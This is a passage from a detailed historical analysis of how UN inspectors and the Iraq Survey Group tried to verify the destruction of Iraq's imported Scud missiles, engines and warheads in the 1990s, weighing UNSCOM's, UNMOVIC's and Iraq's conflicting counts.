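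According to Iraq's *Factual Report on the Implementation by Iraq of Its Obligations*, four UN teams came between March and May 1992, and Iraq made strenuous efforts to dig up the remnants for them. Iraq says UNSCOM then considered Iraq's declaration consistent with the buried evidence. In a later summary that UNMOVIC quotes, UNSCOM said only that since March 1992 it had been able to verify "a number of these weapons and items as destroyed".

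These inspections left room for deception because Iraq led the inspectors to the sites and did much of the digging. In 1997 Iraq admitted that it had secretly removed the remnants of Iraqi-made engines from one of the destruction sites in March and April 1992, while the UN teams were visiting, according to UNSCOM's October 1997 report.

The inspectors may also have had nothing to compare a serial number with during the spring inspections. Michael Newlin, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, said on 26 October 1992 that Russia had provided a thorough list of the Scuds shipped to Iraq, including serial numbers, according to the CNS digest. UNSCOM therefore had the numbers four years before it used them to question Iraq about particular missiles. But Newlin spoke five months after the last spring inspection, and the digest does not give a date for the list's arrival.

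UNSCOM did not consider the matter settled in 1992. That October, according to a CNS summary, a defence journal cited UNSCOM sources as saying that Iraq still seemed to have a few dozen Scuds and a handful of mobile launchers.

### Eighty-nine missiles or eighty-five

In 1992 the press reported that Iraq had disclosed 89 operational missiles that March. By October 1996, in the report that UNMOVIC quotes, UNSCOM was giving the figure from the same disclosure as 85, and it did not explain the change.

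The two declarations may classify the same 92 objects differently, though no source confirms this. In 1992 Iraq declared 89 operational missiles and three training missiles, while the inventory of late 1995 listed 85 imported missiles and seven home-built ones. According to UNSCOM, Iraq explained that the seven were missiles or engines that the army had received for training. Iraq could have presented four of them as operational missiles in 1992 and the other three as training missiles. It had a motive to blur the distinction between imported and home-built missiles at that time, because it was still hiding that it had produced any engines.

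The inspectors confirmed the remains of 86 missiles, a number that is harder to explain. By Iraq's count, only 85 of the secretly destroyed missiles were imported, so either that count was wrong, or the inspectors included at least one home-built missile or mistook pieces of one missile for two. The Iraqi list of serial numbers that the Iraq Survey Group recovered after 2003 also lists 86 imported missiles as secretly destroyed, but this may be a coincidence. If all seven home-built missiles were among the 86 that the inspectors confirmed, only 79 of those were imported.

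### Why UNSCOM went back

By the middle of 1995 UNSCOM had nearly finished its missile investigation. In June it told the Security Council that it could be confident that Iraq no longer had "any significant proscribed capability" in missiles, a passage that Iraq quotes in its *Factual Report*. Since 1994 UNSCOM had also been writing a history of Iraq's missile programme, which Iraq was to authenticate as an official description. Iraq had already certified many parts of it as accurate, according to UNSCOM's April 1997 report to the Council.

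After General Hussein Kamel left for Jordan that August, UNSCOM had to verify much of this again. The most important revelation for identifying the wreckage was that Iraq had been able to build Scuds. George wrote for the aviation news service FlightGlobal that Iraq was thought to have told Ekéus about this to pre-empt Kamel. In 1992, inspectors who found a Scud engine in a pit had little reason to doubt that it was Soviet. Once they knew that Iraq had made engines too, they had to consider that Iraq might have blown up some of its own and kept the same number of Soviet ones.

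In 1996 Iraq admitted that it had diverted missiles, components and production tools while the secret destruction was under way. UNSCOM also concluded that Iraq had tried to falsify evidence of the destruction, though it did not tell the Council how. In July somebody moved "Scud-like" objects near a site that inspectors were about to visit, and by the following April Iraq had still not answered UNSCOM's questions about them.

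Documents or witnesses could have settled some of this, but Iraq supplied few of either. On 4 November 1996 Ekéus asked for specific papers on the secret destruction, and five months later he had received no reply. UNSCOM had also been asking since September to interview people who knew about certain events in the destruction. Iraq did not produce them, and in January 1997 a team that had come partly for these interviews had to suspend its work.

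Iraq's *Factual Report* lists the doubts that UNSCOM raised about the 85 missiles at the end of 1996:

- Eight of the destroyed engines were missing from the debris.
- Six Soviet serial numbers did not appear in Iraq's diaries of missile use.
- Some 30 engines seemed to have lost their core parts before the explosions, perhaps because Iraq wanted the parts for engines of its own.
- Some of the engines in the pits might have been Iraqi-made, taken from training missiles, or already fired, while Iraq hid an equal number of working ones.

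The suspicion about the 30 stripped engines involved the most missiles. Iraq said it had produced some 80 combustion chambers but had never managed to make or assemble a turbo pump. It had imported only about 35 pumps. If Iraq had removed the pumps from 30 Soviet engines before blowing the engines up, inspectors would still have found the 30 wrecked engines it had declared, but Iraq would have kept the scarcest part for 30 new ones.

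UNSCOM had good reason to reopen the question, because Iraq's own admissions had undermined the first inspection's assumption that a wrecked Scud engine meant a wrecked Soviet missile. Iraq says UNSCOM did so "in order to deliberately prolong" the missile file, and therefore the sanctions.

### Why UNSCOM counted engines

To count destroyed missiles, an inspector needs a part that each missile has exactly one of, that survives an explosion, and that is hard to replace with something similar. The airframe survives explosions poorly, and Iraq declared that it could build the whole airframe itself, so a piece of propellant tank in the desert might never have belonged to a Soviet missile.

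UNSCOM explained the choice in its final report, when discussing the home-built missiles. Iraq had acquired airframe parts from so many sources, and destroyed them in such a way, that drawing up a balance for them was "practically impossible". UNSCOM therefore concentrated on engines and guidance instruments, and thought that if it could account for these, gaps elsewhere would matter less. The same argument applies at least as well to the imported missiles, because they had kept their numbered Soviet engines and a hidden airframe was not much use without an engine.

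In its published report of October 1997, UNSCOM said it had accounted for the secretly destroyed missiles by means such as "a key numbered component of an engine", but it did not name the component. In its final report, it treated the combustion chamber (with its nozzle) and the turbo pump as the engine's two major components.

The chamber seems more likely than the turbo pump. If UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had stripped some engines, the pump was the obvious part to take, and inspectors would not want to rely on a part that might be missing. The chamber also has to withstand burning propellant under high pressure, so it is stronger than the tanks, whose walls are thin to save weight. But the pump remains possible, because it is sturdy too and the supplier had given UNSCOM serial numbers for other components as well as engines.

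Many engines seem to have survived the explosions fairly well. When UNSCOM searched the destruction sites again early in 1997, it found four engines it described as complete.

### Eight days of digging

At the beginning of November 1996, UNSCOM sent an excavation team, UNSCOM 158, to Iraq, mainly to obtain solid data on how many missiles Iraq had disposed of, especially in the secret destruction. UNSCOM planned to dig up the remnants, take them out of the country and analyse them at a specialised facility offered by a government. It hoped to have some of the major findings by mid-December, when Ekéus and Tariq Aziz were due to discuss the missile account, and to include the final results in its April 1997 report.

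On 6 November, the team started work at the site where the remnants were buried. According to UNSCOM, the inspectors and Iraq's representatives photographed and filmed every excavated item, and experts from both sides made a first assessment together on the spot. This made it hard for either side to claim later that the other had added or removed a piece after the digging began.

By 14 November the team had taken about half of the remnants to UNSCOM's monitoring centre in Baghdad, where it was preparing them for shipment. That day General Amer Rashid, Iraq's oil minister, told the chief inspector that Iraq would not let the remnants leave the country.

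The remnants included about 130 engines, although Iraq had declared only 85 imported missiles as secretly destroyed. UNSCOM's reports do not explain the larger figure, but those 85 and the 48 destroyed under supervision in July 1991 add up to 133. Iraq also says that the later digging covered missiles "destroyed either unilaterally or under UNSCOM supervision". UNSCOM had good reason to test both groups together, because if it had collected only 85 engines, Iraq could have used wrecks from the supervised destruction to cover for missing missiles. Collecting the engines from both groups let UNSCOM check whether there were enough for all 133 missiles.

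### The dispute over taking the engines abroad

When Amer Rashid telephoned Ekéus on 15 November, Ekéus told him that the refusal violated resolution 687. Iraq had suggested doing the laboratory work in Iraq, but Ekéus said the country lacked the facilities and capabilities. He promised to share the results. The next day Amer Rashid said that Iraq would not change its position and that the matter should wait until Ekéus came to Baghdad.

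Ekéus came on 8 December without the laboratory findings. His experts showed the Iraqis that they could not account for every missile Iraq had at the end of the Gulf War, however they analysed the information Iraq had provided. Aziz acknowledged that Iraq could do more on some points, but he would not release the engines.

On 30 December the Security Council met for five minutes to discuss the matter. In a statement printed in the United Nations' *Security Council deplores Iraq's refusal to allow removal of about 130 missile engines* (1996), it affirmed that Iraq was required to let UNSCOM remove the engines and invited governments to offer their laboratories. The Council set no deadline and threatened no penalty. It also supported UNSCOM's examining the engines either abroad or by sending international experts to Iraq; the second option was closer to what Iraq wanted. A month later Ekéus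 complained that the Council had reminded Iraq of its obligations as if Iraq had forgotten to pay a dentist's bill.

Iraq had several reasons for refusing. It wanted its own people to take part in the investigation, and Aziz was still asking for this in February. But UNSCOM could hardly let the government under investigation help examine the evidence, and Ekéus ruled it out. Iraq also reportedly wanted the engines to go to Russia or France, while UNSCOM wanted them analysed in the United States. Iraq's worry about this was understandable, because the United States had led the war against it six years earlier and Iraq would have had little means of checking an American laboratory's results.

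Iraq's 2002 *Factual Report* gave another reason. It said Iraq had already spent six months digging up the sites again and had sent delegations to Russia to check the engines' serial numbers at the factory. According to Iraq, the factory's answers embarrassed UNSCOM, which then "resorted to a new trick" and asked to remove the engines. UNSCOM's account contradicts this sequence. Its team arrived in November 1996 with the removal already planned and a laboratory arranged, so UNSCOM cannot have invented the demand after seeing the factory's results.

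### Four engines that both sides wanted

UNSCOM resumed digging in January 1997 with a new team, UNSCOM 177. In November the inspectors had worked where Iraq had buried the remnants, and now they also searched the places where Iraq said it had blown up the missiles. In two months they found four complete engines that Iraq had never presented.

Iraq's foreign ministry announced the discovery on 13 January as confirmation that Iraq had destroyed all its banned missiles. UNSCOM took the four engines as proof that it had been right in December to say that Iraq had not presented all its engines for verification. The discovery partly supported both claims. Iraq's account of the destruction had been incomplete, but the missing engines were at the destruction sites, where they should have been if Iraq had told the truth about destroying them.

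By Iraq's account, eight engines were missing when UNSCOM started. This discovery should have reduced the number to four, but UNSCOM ended with two missing. Nobody has explained how it accounted for the difference. Further digging might have turned up two more engines, or the laboratories might have identified them among pieces UNSCOM already had.

### The agreement of February 1997

Ekéus returned to Baghdad on 20 February. During three days of talks, the two sides compared serial numbers and other data to make sure they were starting from the same facts. Iraq offered new explanations of how many missiles it had secretly destroyed and how. Aziz finally agreed that the engines could leave Iraq.

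The terms are in a joint statement that UNSCOM's deputy chairman sent to the Security Council the next day (Duelfer, 1997, *Letter dated 24 February 1997 from the Deputy Executive Chairman*). International experts would do the analysis under UNSCOM's supervision, in laboratories that governments had offered. UNSCOM would examine some of the components in Iraq before the engines left. It would pass its findings to the Iraqi government as they came in and would not publish its conclusions without consulting Iraq first.

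Iraq did not get a place in the laboratories, but it won a right to be consulted. It would be able to see and dispute the results before the Security Council saw them, though UNSCOM could still publish them over Iraq's objections. Ekéus had already offered in November to share the results, so Iraq gained little by holding out.

Iraq's refusal to release the engines lasted from 14 November to 23 February, a little over three months, and the engines left Iraq in March. UNSCOM complained of "a meaningless delay of four months", which had kept the results out of its April report. Iraq complains that UNSCOM drew out the tests for another six months. The first laboratory started on 24 March and UNSCOM reported the result on 6 October, so six months is about right. But the laboratories had well over a hundred damaged engines to deal with, and if Iraq had released the engines in November, the same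 tests would probably have ended by early summer.

### What the laboratories had to find out

In the second week of March the engines left, via Bahrain, for a US Defense Department laboratory in Huntsville, Alabama. From 17 to 21 March UNSCOM held a seminar with representatives of the national laboratories and the experts who would supervise the work. They looked at every engine and decided what each laboratory should do with it. The American work began on 24 March and the French on 7 April. Russia also helped. UNSCOM did not mention this in April, but in October it thanked the governments of France, Russia and the United States for facilities and other support.

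UNSCOM needed to know which missile each engine had come from. If the laboratories could read the serial number, UNSCOM could look it up on the supplier's list and see whether Iraq had recorded that missile as secretly destroyed. But a number on one part shows only where that part came from, so the laboratories also had to determine whether the engine was a Soviet original, whether it had already been fired, and whether critical parts that Iraq could not make had been removed.

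UNSCOM did not publish the tests themselves in its October report. The table lists the substitutions Iraq might have tried and some likely ways of detecting each.

| What Iraq might have presented | How UNSCOM could have detected it |
|---|---|
| An engine built in Iraq | No matching number on the supplier's list; differences in the metal or the welding |
| A Soviet engine already fired in a test | Traces of burning inside the chamber; a serial number that Iraq's records list as used |
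| An engine from a training missile | A serial number that belongs to none of the 819 combat missiles |
| An engine from one of the 48 missiles destroyed under supervision | Too few engines for all 133 missiles together |
| A Soviet engine without its pump | The missing part, if the explosion had left the rest in place |

Iraq had used up seven missiles in tests on a stand, and their engines would have stayed in the country. It could have thrown one of these used engines into a pit and kept a working missile. If the old serial number was legible, UNSCOM could have found it in the test records. If Iraq had filed the number off or stamped on a new one, the inspectors would have had to judge from the condition of the metal whether the engine had been used.

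This probably required a good laboratory, because an expert would have to distinguish the marks of a normal engine firing from those of demolition and corrosion. Explosives also heat and tear metal, and these engines had then spent more than five years in the ground. Ekéus's claim that nobody could do the work in Iraq is plausible, although he was not a neutral judge.

Involving more than one country also helped. An American laboratory might have been suspected of finding too little, and a Russian one of protecting an old customer. Iraq had reportedly wanted to send the engines to France and Russia in the first place, so it would have had difficulty dismissing a result that both had helped to produce, though in the end it did not want to.

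### Eighty-three engines

In October 1997 UNSCOM reported that it had identified engine remnants from 83 of the 85 missiles. Ten months earlier it had been unable to balance the account. The improvement came from new excavations, laboratory work and the comparison of serial numbers, since UNSCOM was still complaining in April that Iraq had provided "practically no new disclosures".

Iraq claims that the tests "proved the falsehood of the Commission's allegations and suspicions". UNSCOM's published result supports much of this claim. UNSCOM attributed the 83 engines to missiles that Iraq had declared destroyed, which it should not have done if it still believed that Iraq had substituted home-built or used engines. So Iraq had spent more than three months withholding evidence that largely confirmed its own account. It may have feared that the laboratories would find something, or simply objected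 to the procedure. Either way, UNSCOM would have been wrong to take Iraq's refusal as a sign that dozens of the 85 missiles still existed.

The result is weaker evidence about the 30 engines that UNSCOM thought Iraq had stripped for parts. An engine without its turbo pump could still correctly count as the remains of a destroyed missile, because that missile would never fly again. UNSCOM gave the total of 83 in October 1997 and again in its final report, but it did not say in either account of the imported missiles how many of the engines were incomplete. The only evidence that the laboratories cleared Iraq on this point is Iraq's own statement. If Iraq did save some pumps, they belong in the account of home-built missiles.

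The laboratories also could not easily tell when Iraq had destroyed a missile. An engine blown up in October 1991 looks much like one blown up that July, and UNSCOM did change its dates for the destruction. In theory, Iraq could have kept some missiles for years and blown them up shortly before the excavations. The 1992 inspections, though flawed, are evidence against this. If UN teams saw the remains of 86 missiles that spring, and no more than seven were home-built, Iraq must have destroyed at least 79 of the 85 imported missiles by then, unless the inspectors counted some wrecks twice.

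## The two missing missiles and what the count of 817 established

UNSCOM had found no engines for two of the 85 missiles that Iraq destroyed in secret, so it counted 817 of the 819 imported missiles as accounted for. It repeated this figure to the Security Council in November 1997, during a crisis in which Iraq had tried to exclude American inspectors and UNSCOM had temporarily withdrawn its staff to Bahrain. UNSCOM's experts briefed the Council and then the press on 19 November. According to the United Nations (1997) summary of the press briefing, Fouad El Khatib, a French missile inspector, said that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 missiles but had been unable to verify the state of Iraq's own missile production.

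Two days later UNSCOM's advisory board of commissioners held an emergency session in New York. The board normally met only twice a year, according to Disarmament Diplomacy. The Council had asked for advice on making the inspections more effective, and the commissioners also reviewed each type of weapon. UNSCOM's *Emergency session of the United Nations Special Commission* (1997) records that they declared themselves "satisfied" that 817 of the 819 missiles had been "effectively accounted for".

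### What the commissioners' verdict claimed

UNSCOM considered a missile accounted for when it accepted an explanation of what had happened to the missile. For 686 of the 817, the explanation was that Iraq had used them up or, in two cases, sent them back. The commissioners did not define "effectively", but the word suggests they knew the evidence for some missiles fell short of proof. Their finding covered only imported missiles, so it excluded anything Iraq had built itself.

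The number of missing missiles depended on how much evidence UNSCOM demanded. It accepted Iraqi documents for most of the missiles fired in war or in tests, but for the secretly destroyed ones it wanted to see an engine. A different rule would have given a different total:

| Evidence required | Missiles accounted for |
|---|---|
| Iraqi documents, for every missile that UNSCOM did not see destroyed | 819 |
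| Iraqi documents for missiles already used, engine remnants for those secretly destroyed (UNSCOM's rule) | 817 |
| Destruction in front of inspectors, or an identified engine | 131 |

The number of missing missiles, two, is therefore a poor guide to how many Iraq might have kept. Iraq may have blown up both, as it claimed, and any missile it falsely recorded as fired would be among the 817 accounted for.

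In the next paragraph of their report, the commissioners said Iraq still had to explain its home-built missiles (including seven that it said were for training), its warheads of all kinds, and "major missile parts". The Security Council endorsed their conclusions on 3 December, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*.

The two missing missiles were not on that list, and UNSCOM left them off again in June 1998, when it set priorities for its remaining work. Those priorities, reproduced in UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999), part of its final report, concern warheads, propellant, and home-built missiles and their parts. UNSCOM still wanted to rule out hidden missiles, but it hoped to do this by accounting for the warheads and propellant they would need. This was a sensible use of its time, because two engines lost in the desert might never be found.

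UNSCOM also kept looking for a direct count of Iraq's stock. In November 1998, it asked for the diary of a brigadier in the missile force and for a report that the force's commander had written on 30 January 1991, during the Gulf War (UNSCOM 1998). It said it needed accurate information on how many missiles Iraq had possessed. The commander's report could have confirmed UNSCOM's calculated figure of 133 or shown that some of the earlier launches were invented.

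### Whether Iraq stripped the missiles first

A destroyed engine does not prove that the whole missile was destroyed, because Iraq could have removed valuable parts first. UNSCOM raised this possibility in the briefing of 19 November. The Government of Iraq replied five days later in its *Lettre datée du 24 novembre 1997* (1997). According to the letter, UNSCOM claimed to have evidence that in several cases vital parts had been removed from missiles before their destruction and used in others. The letter also says UNSCOM was convinced that 817 airframes had been destroyed, but not that the vital parts had been destroyed with them.

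Iraq's paraphrase can't be exact, because Iraq had fired most of the 817 missiles. The objection only makes sense for the 83 that Iraq destroyed in secret and whose engines UNSCOM had identified.

In the French version of its letter, Iraq defines the disputed "vital elements" as three parts of the engine: the turbo pump, the stabiliser and the regulator. The last two probably controlled the flow of propellant. The argument therefore mainly continued the one about the 30 engines that UNSCOM had suspected Iraq of stripping. Iraq wrote the letter in Arabic, and the UN's Spanish translation, Government of Iraq (1997), calls the disputed parts "partes rectoras", roughly "controlling parts", which sounds like guidance equipment.

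Iraq denied having recovered any part from the missiles before destroying them. It pointed out that UNSCOM had proposed foreign laboratories as the best way to check this. American, French and Russian laboratories then examined the engines and, according to Iraq, could not prove that anything had been missing before the explosions. Iraq also argued that its own engine parts did not work well enough for anyone to build a usable engine around a salvaged pump. It said its experiments with those parts had continued until 7 January 1991 without leading to production, and it challenged UNSCOM to produce any evidence to the contrary.

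The argument about Iraq's own engines is weaker than it looks. In the same letter, Iraq said it had been unable to make or import stabilisers and regulators before the war. It said the ones in its four test flights, three of which failed, were Russian-made. They must have come from Soviet engines or spare parts. Iraq had therefore already put Soviet parts into its own engines, and it had no other source for either part if it wanted to build more. That gave it a good reason to save these parts from the missiles it was about to blow up.

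Still, a motive does not show that Iraq stripped the missiles, and the evidence on the engine parts favours Iraq. If the laboratories had found clear signs of stripping, UNSCOM would have had good reason to publish them. According to the United Nations, UNSCOM mentioned none when it reported the laboratory results in October. Its final account of the imported missiles mentioned none either, although it described in detail what other laboratories had found on the warheads. But Iraq claimed only that the laboratories had failed to prove removal. That failure does not rule it out, because after an explosion it may be impossible to tell whether a missing pump was unscrewed or blown off.

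The evidence on guidance equipment is worse for Iraq. A Scud needs gyroscopes to hold its course, and Iraq admitted in the letter that it lacked the industry to make a guidance and control system. Yet UNSCOM reported that Iraq had kept some of the original imported gyroscopic instruments until late 1995, four years after it had supposedly finished destroying the missiles. UNSCOM asked why Iraq had continued to work on such instruments if it had no missiles left to put them in. The instruments show that important Scud parts survived the secret destruction, but they don't prove that anybody stripped a missile, because they may have been spares or Iraq may have bought them for its own production.

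UNSCOM had decided that it could treat guidance equipment as secondary if it could solidly account for the missiles, launchers, warheads and propellant. It never managed this for the warheads or the propellant, so by its own rule the guidance equipment still mattered. But gyroscopes are useless without the rest of a missile, and Iraq would still have needed an engine. The parts Iraq might have saved from the 83 wrecks are a reason to look harder at its home-built engines, but they do not make the count of imported missiles wrong.

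### UNMOVIC's fourteen doubtful missiles

UNMOVIC, which took over from UNSCOM, reviewed the account shortly before the 2003 invasion. Its *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) repeats the finding that 817 missiles were "effectively" accounted for and adds that the commissioners had endorsed it. UNMOVIC put "effectively" in quotation marks, however, and objected that nobody had independently verified how Iraq had used some of the missiles. It doubted Iraq's account of fourteen missiles that UNSCOM had counted among the 817, but was not interested in the two that lacked engines.

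Iraq said it had used up these fourteen Scuds as targets in a project to develop a way to shoot down missiles. Some Iraqi documents supported this, but UNMOVIC found it questionable that Iraq would have used valuable operational missiles as targets, and outside data could confirm only a very small number of launches from that period. It concluded that Iraq might have kept some of its missiles. Iraq sent more information about the project in February 2003, but UNMOVIC was not satisfied and asked for videotapes and tracking data. It also asked again for the commander's January 1991 report, together with another he wrote that May.

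UNMOVIC was right to look among the missiles Iraq had recorded as used, because the evidence for many of them was weaker than for the ones in the pits. But its specific suspicion is not very strong. Iraq declared using 69 missiles in tests and experiments, so it was clearly willing to use up Scuds for development work. The best support for UNMOVIC's doubt is the lack of outside confirmation, and videotapes of the launches could have settled the matter.

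### The list that Iraq kept to itself

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group (ISG) recovered Iraq's own attempt to work out what happened to each missile. The ISG's *Resolving the Retained Scud-Variant Missile Question* reproduces the list of serial numbers and describes the accompanying papers, which included the contract numbers. An Iraqi engineer told the ISG that the summary headed "Facts" was the most accurate account. It explains what happened to 816 of the 819 missiles, and a separate note covers the other three.

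A count of the fates marked on the list gives the following totals, next to those in UNSCOM's table:

| What became of the missiles | UNSCOM's table | Recovered list |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training or returned | 8 | 8 |
| Fired in the Iran–Iraq war | 516 | 516 |
| Used in tests and experiments | 69 | 65 |
| Fired in the Gulf War | 93 | 93 |
| Destroyed under supervision | 48 | 48 |
| Secretly destroyed | 85 | 86 |
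| Explained separately | – | 3 |
| Total | 819 | 819 |

The two accounts agree on the totals for four categories, which together cover 665 missiles. They differ only in how many missiles were tested and how many were secretly destroyed. The list does not show which of the tested missiles were the fourteen whose use as targets UNMOVIC later doubted. But it has only four fewer tested missiles than Iraq declared, so if its compilers reclassified only those four, at least ten of the fourteen are still marked as tested. This is some evidence that Iraq did use them as targets, provided that the compilers recorded the missiles honestly.

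The Iraq Survey Group also learned that Iraqi officials had apparently compiled their official account of the secret destruction from eyewitness reports rather than by matching serial numbers. They had supposedly interviewed more than a hundred soldiers and others who had seen, or claimed to have seen, what happened to the missiles. The group thought this method so error-prone that Iraq should probably not have sent the result to the UN as its official position.

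If this is correct, Iraq's claim that it kept no written records of the destruction is more believable, because officials with a proper record would hardly have needed a hundred witnesses. It also suggests that some of the contradictions UNSCOM took for deception were failures of memory. A soldier who helped blow up missiles at night might well remember the number of trucks but not the missiles' serial numbers. Faulty memory doesn't excuse some of Iraq's other false statements, such as its story that it had lost the mobile launchers in the war with Iran.

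By early 1998, Iraqi officials probably had a better account than the one they had given the UN. They reportedly never handed it over, and Iraq still used different figures in its December 2002 declaration. The ISG does not explain why. Iraq may have feared that a correction, even of four missiles, would lead UNSCOM to reopen a count it had just accepted. The list would have been far more useful to the inspectors than another set of totals, because they could have compared it line by line with the Soviet serial numbers.

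### Three serial numbers that did not fit

The separate note covers missiles 853667, 853648 and 866417. The compilers could not simply assign a fate to any of them, for a different reason in each case.

An engineer's diary recorded that engine 878426 had powered a test flight on 28 December 1990. But its remnants later turned up in the debris of the secretly destroyed missiles, and laboratory tests indicated that it had never been fired, so the diary entry had to be wrong. According to the compilers, somebody had replaced it with the engine of missile 853667 before the flight. The engine of 853667 was therefore used up in the test, and 878426 was blown up in 1991.

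An inspector who trusted the diary would have found an unexpected engine in the pits and failed to find 853667, which should have been there. The exchange explains both discrepancies without changing the total. The ISG mentions no remains of 853667's engine, so the explanation depends on the flight having taken place. Another Iraqi document gives some support for the flight, citing military orders of 26 December 1990 for three warheads used in tests. If a missile did fly two days later without engine 878426, it must have used another engine. The ISG did not list this missile among those whose accounting was incomplete.

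The evidence for **853648** is an object that was seen in the debris in 1992, under the number 8507101, but was gone when the debris was rechecked in 1996. The ISG's text calls it "the warhead for the engine", which makes little sense, and the next entry calls it an engine. The phrase may be a mistranslation of "engine head", the part that injects propellant into the combustion chamber.

An engine head in the pits would be decent evidence that Iraq had destroyed the missile, but a warhead would be much weaker evidence because Iraq could have fitted it to any Scud. In either case, the compilers also had to know that number 8507101 belonged to missile 853648, and the ISG does not say how they knew.

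**866417.** A nozzle found in the debris in 1992 had a damaged serial number, of which only "8-2-16" was legible. The compilers considered 852016 and 8552216, but the Soviet Union had never delivered missiles with those numbers. This nozzle had also disappeared by 1996. The only other trace of the missile was a document from Project 144/2, which worked on the Al Hussein, recording that engine 866417 was there to be modified.

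The number read from the nozzle is a poor match for 866417. If each dash stands for one illegible digit, the third digit should be 2 and the last should be 6, but in 866417 they are 6 and 7. If the nozzle did come from that missile, whoever read it got two of the four legible digits wrong. Nine other missiles on Iraq's list, including 866516 and 853616, fit better because they differ from the reading only in the third digit. The list records seven of the nine as fired in war and two as used in tests, so none should have been in the pits either. The compilers may have linked the nozzle to 866417 by elimination, because they had one nozzle without a missile and one missile without an engine.

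The ISG judged that the accounting for missiles 853648 and 866417 was still incomplete. Both objects could have vanished for innocent reasons between 1992 and 1996. The Government of Iraq said that local people had carried off metal from some of the destruction sites, and Iraq had secretly dug up and removed engine remnants in the spring of 1992. But neither object had been firmly tied to its missile, so finding them again would have helped only if a laboratory could have read the numbers better.

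These may be the two missiles for which UNSCOM had found no engine, but UNSCOM did not give the serial numbers of those two when it reported the result. The ISG's remark that 853648 was "considered unaccounted for" after the recheck suggests a match, but the totals do not fit well. If Iraq destroyed both open missiles in secret and used 853667 in a test, the list has 88 secretly destroyed missiles and 66 tested ones, while UNSCOM had 85 and 69. Three missiles would have moved from the tested category to the secretly destroyed one, and the ISG's notes do not identify them. The exchange of engines cannot explain the difference, because it moves one missile in each direction.

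The totals fit if Iraq originally declared that missile 878426 and the three with separate explanations were used in tests. The compilers would then have moved 878426 to the secretly destroyed missiles, raising that figure from 85 to 86, and set the other three aside, leaving 65 tests. But the two missiles that UNSCOM was missing would then be different ones, which the list marks as secretly destroyed although UNSCOM never found their engines. That would leave four imported missiles, not two, without good evidence of what happened to them.

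## Counting the warheads

Inspectors could account for a missile by finding its engine in a desert pit, but the engine didn't show what had happened to the warhead. Iraq kept its warheads in their own containers and hid many of them separately after the Gulf War, so UNSCOM drew up a second account for them. It hoped this would also help check the missile count, because Iraq had little reason to keep a warhead without a missile to put it on.

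Iraq bought 819 warheads with its 819 missiles. It also declared 121 combat warheads that it had made itself or still had under construction in April 1991, and these fitted the imported missiles too. From both kinds it had prepared 75 special warheads, 50 for chemical agents and 25 for biological ones. UNSCOM set out what Iraq said had become of all 940 warheads:

| What became of the warheads | Imported | Iraqi-made |
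|---|---|---|
| Spent before 1980 | 8 | 0 |
| Fired in the Iran–Iraq war | 515 | 0 |
| Used in tests and development | 52 | 12 |
| Fired in the Gulf War | 87 | 6 |
| Destroyed under supervision | 37 | 13 |
| Declared as secretly destroyed | 120 | 90 |
| Total | 819 | 121 |

By these figures, Iraq had 260 warheads left in April 1991 for 133 operational missiles, or nearly two for each. This makes the warhead count a poor check on the missile count, since Iraq could have kept dozens of spare warheads without keeping any missiles.

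The evidence for some of these lines was weak. Outside observers could confirm nearly all of Iraq's launches in the Gulf War, but they couldn't tell whether a missile carried an imported warhead or an Iraqi one. The Iraqi-made column balances because Iraq calculated its total by adding the warheads it said it had destroyed to those it said it had used, according to an expert report attached to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 19 February 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998). The column would have balanced however many warheads Iraq had left out.

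UNSCOM wanted production records and received almost none. One Iraqi document listed 40 Al Hussein warheads in a workshop on 16 January 1991, which did not match Iraq's other declarations. The experts thought it credible that Iraq had made 121 warheads in twelve months of production, but Iraq couldn't say clearly when production had started and ended.

### Digging for nose cones

According to Iraq, UNSCOM could account for only 30 per cent of the imported warheads in July 1997. The next month, Iraqi crews supervised by UNSCOM began digging both where Iraq said it had blown up the warheads and where it had buried the pieces. By early February 1998 they had recovered and catalogued more than 2,000 items.

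UNSCOM and Iraq went through the results at a technical evaluation meeting in Baghdad from 1 to 6 February. UNSCOM brought experts from six countries, including China, Russia and the United States, and General Amer Rashid led the Iraqi delegation. Because an explosion breaks a warhead into many pieces, the two sides had to agree on which piece to count. They chose the nose cone for imported warheads and for all special ones, and a structural ring for Iraqi-made warheads. Iraqi-made special warheads therefore belonged in two of the counts, and adding the counts together would have counted those warheads twice.

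Using these methods, UNSCOM and Iraq arrived at nearly the same figures but reported very different rates of success. UNSCOM had found 79 of the 118 imported warheads it was looking for, or 67 per cent. Iraq claimed 134 of 157, or 85 per cent, because it included warheads destroyed under supervision. Adding 39 such warheads to both of UNSCOM's numbers, and 16 warheads whose place in the account was in dispute to the number found, gives Iraq's figures exactly. UNSCOM was right to leave out the 39, because nobody doubted that they were gone and including them only raised the percentage.

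By June 1998 the crews had dug up every site that Iraq had declared, and UNSCOM presumed that they had collected all the remnants. The final results were:

| What UNSCOM counted | Declared | Recovered or otherwise accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Special warheads, secretly destroyed | 45 | 43–45 |
| Imported conventional warheads, destroyed secretly or under supervision | 107 | 83 |
| Iraqi-made warheads of all types, counted by imported rings | 196–200 | 170–180 |

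### What the rings could show

The third line is probably a count of rings rather than warheads, because Iraq had declared only 121 warheads of its own. At the February meeting Iraq said that it had imported 196 rings of one type, which matches the lower figure for the declared quantity.

Iraq also said that it couldn't make this ring itself. If that was true, it could have built at most 196 warheads. The declared warheads would have used 121 of the 196 rings, leaving 75 spares. If inspectors found every ring, whether loose or in a wrecked warhead, they would know that Iraq had none left for a hidden warhead. This gave UNSCOM a check on Iraqi production that didn't depend on production records.

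UNSCOM came fairly close, with 16 to 30 rings missing. A missing ring does not necessarily mean a missing warhead, since it may have been a spare that somebody melted down or threw away. The limit of 196 was also less firm than it looks, because Iraq had imported unmachined rings too, which it claimed it had failed to finish. The experts found this hard to accept, because Iraq had made other rings by similar processes and should have been able to finish these. They recommended that Iraq account for the unmachined rings as well.

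### Three ways to reach 819

Iraq broke down its imported warheads in at least three ways, although the total did not come from adding up its own claims. The Iraq Survey Group compared two of these breakdowns, one from Iraq's formal disclosure of 1996 and one from an internal Iraqi document of 12 December 1997. UNSCOM's 1999 table adds a third, based on what Iraq declared in 1998. The categories differ slightly, so the first line below combines several of them.

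| What became of the imported warheads | Iraq's 1996 disclosure | Iraqi document, December 1997 | UNSCOM's 1999 table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned, or used in training, tests and analysis | 60 | 59 | 60 |
| Fired in the Iran–Iraq war | 516 | 516 | 515 |
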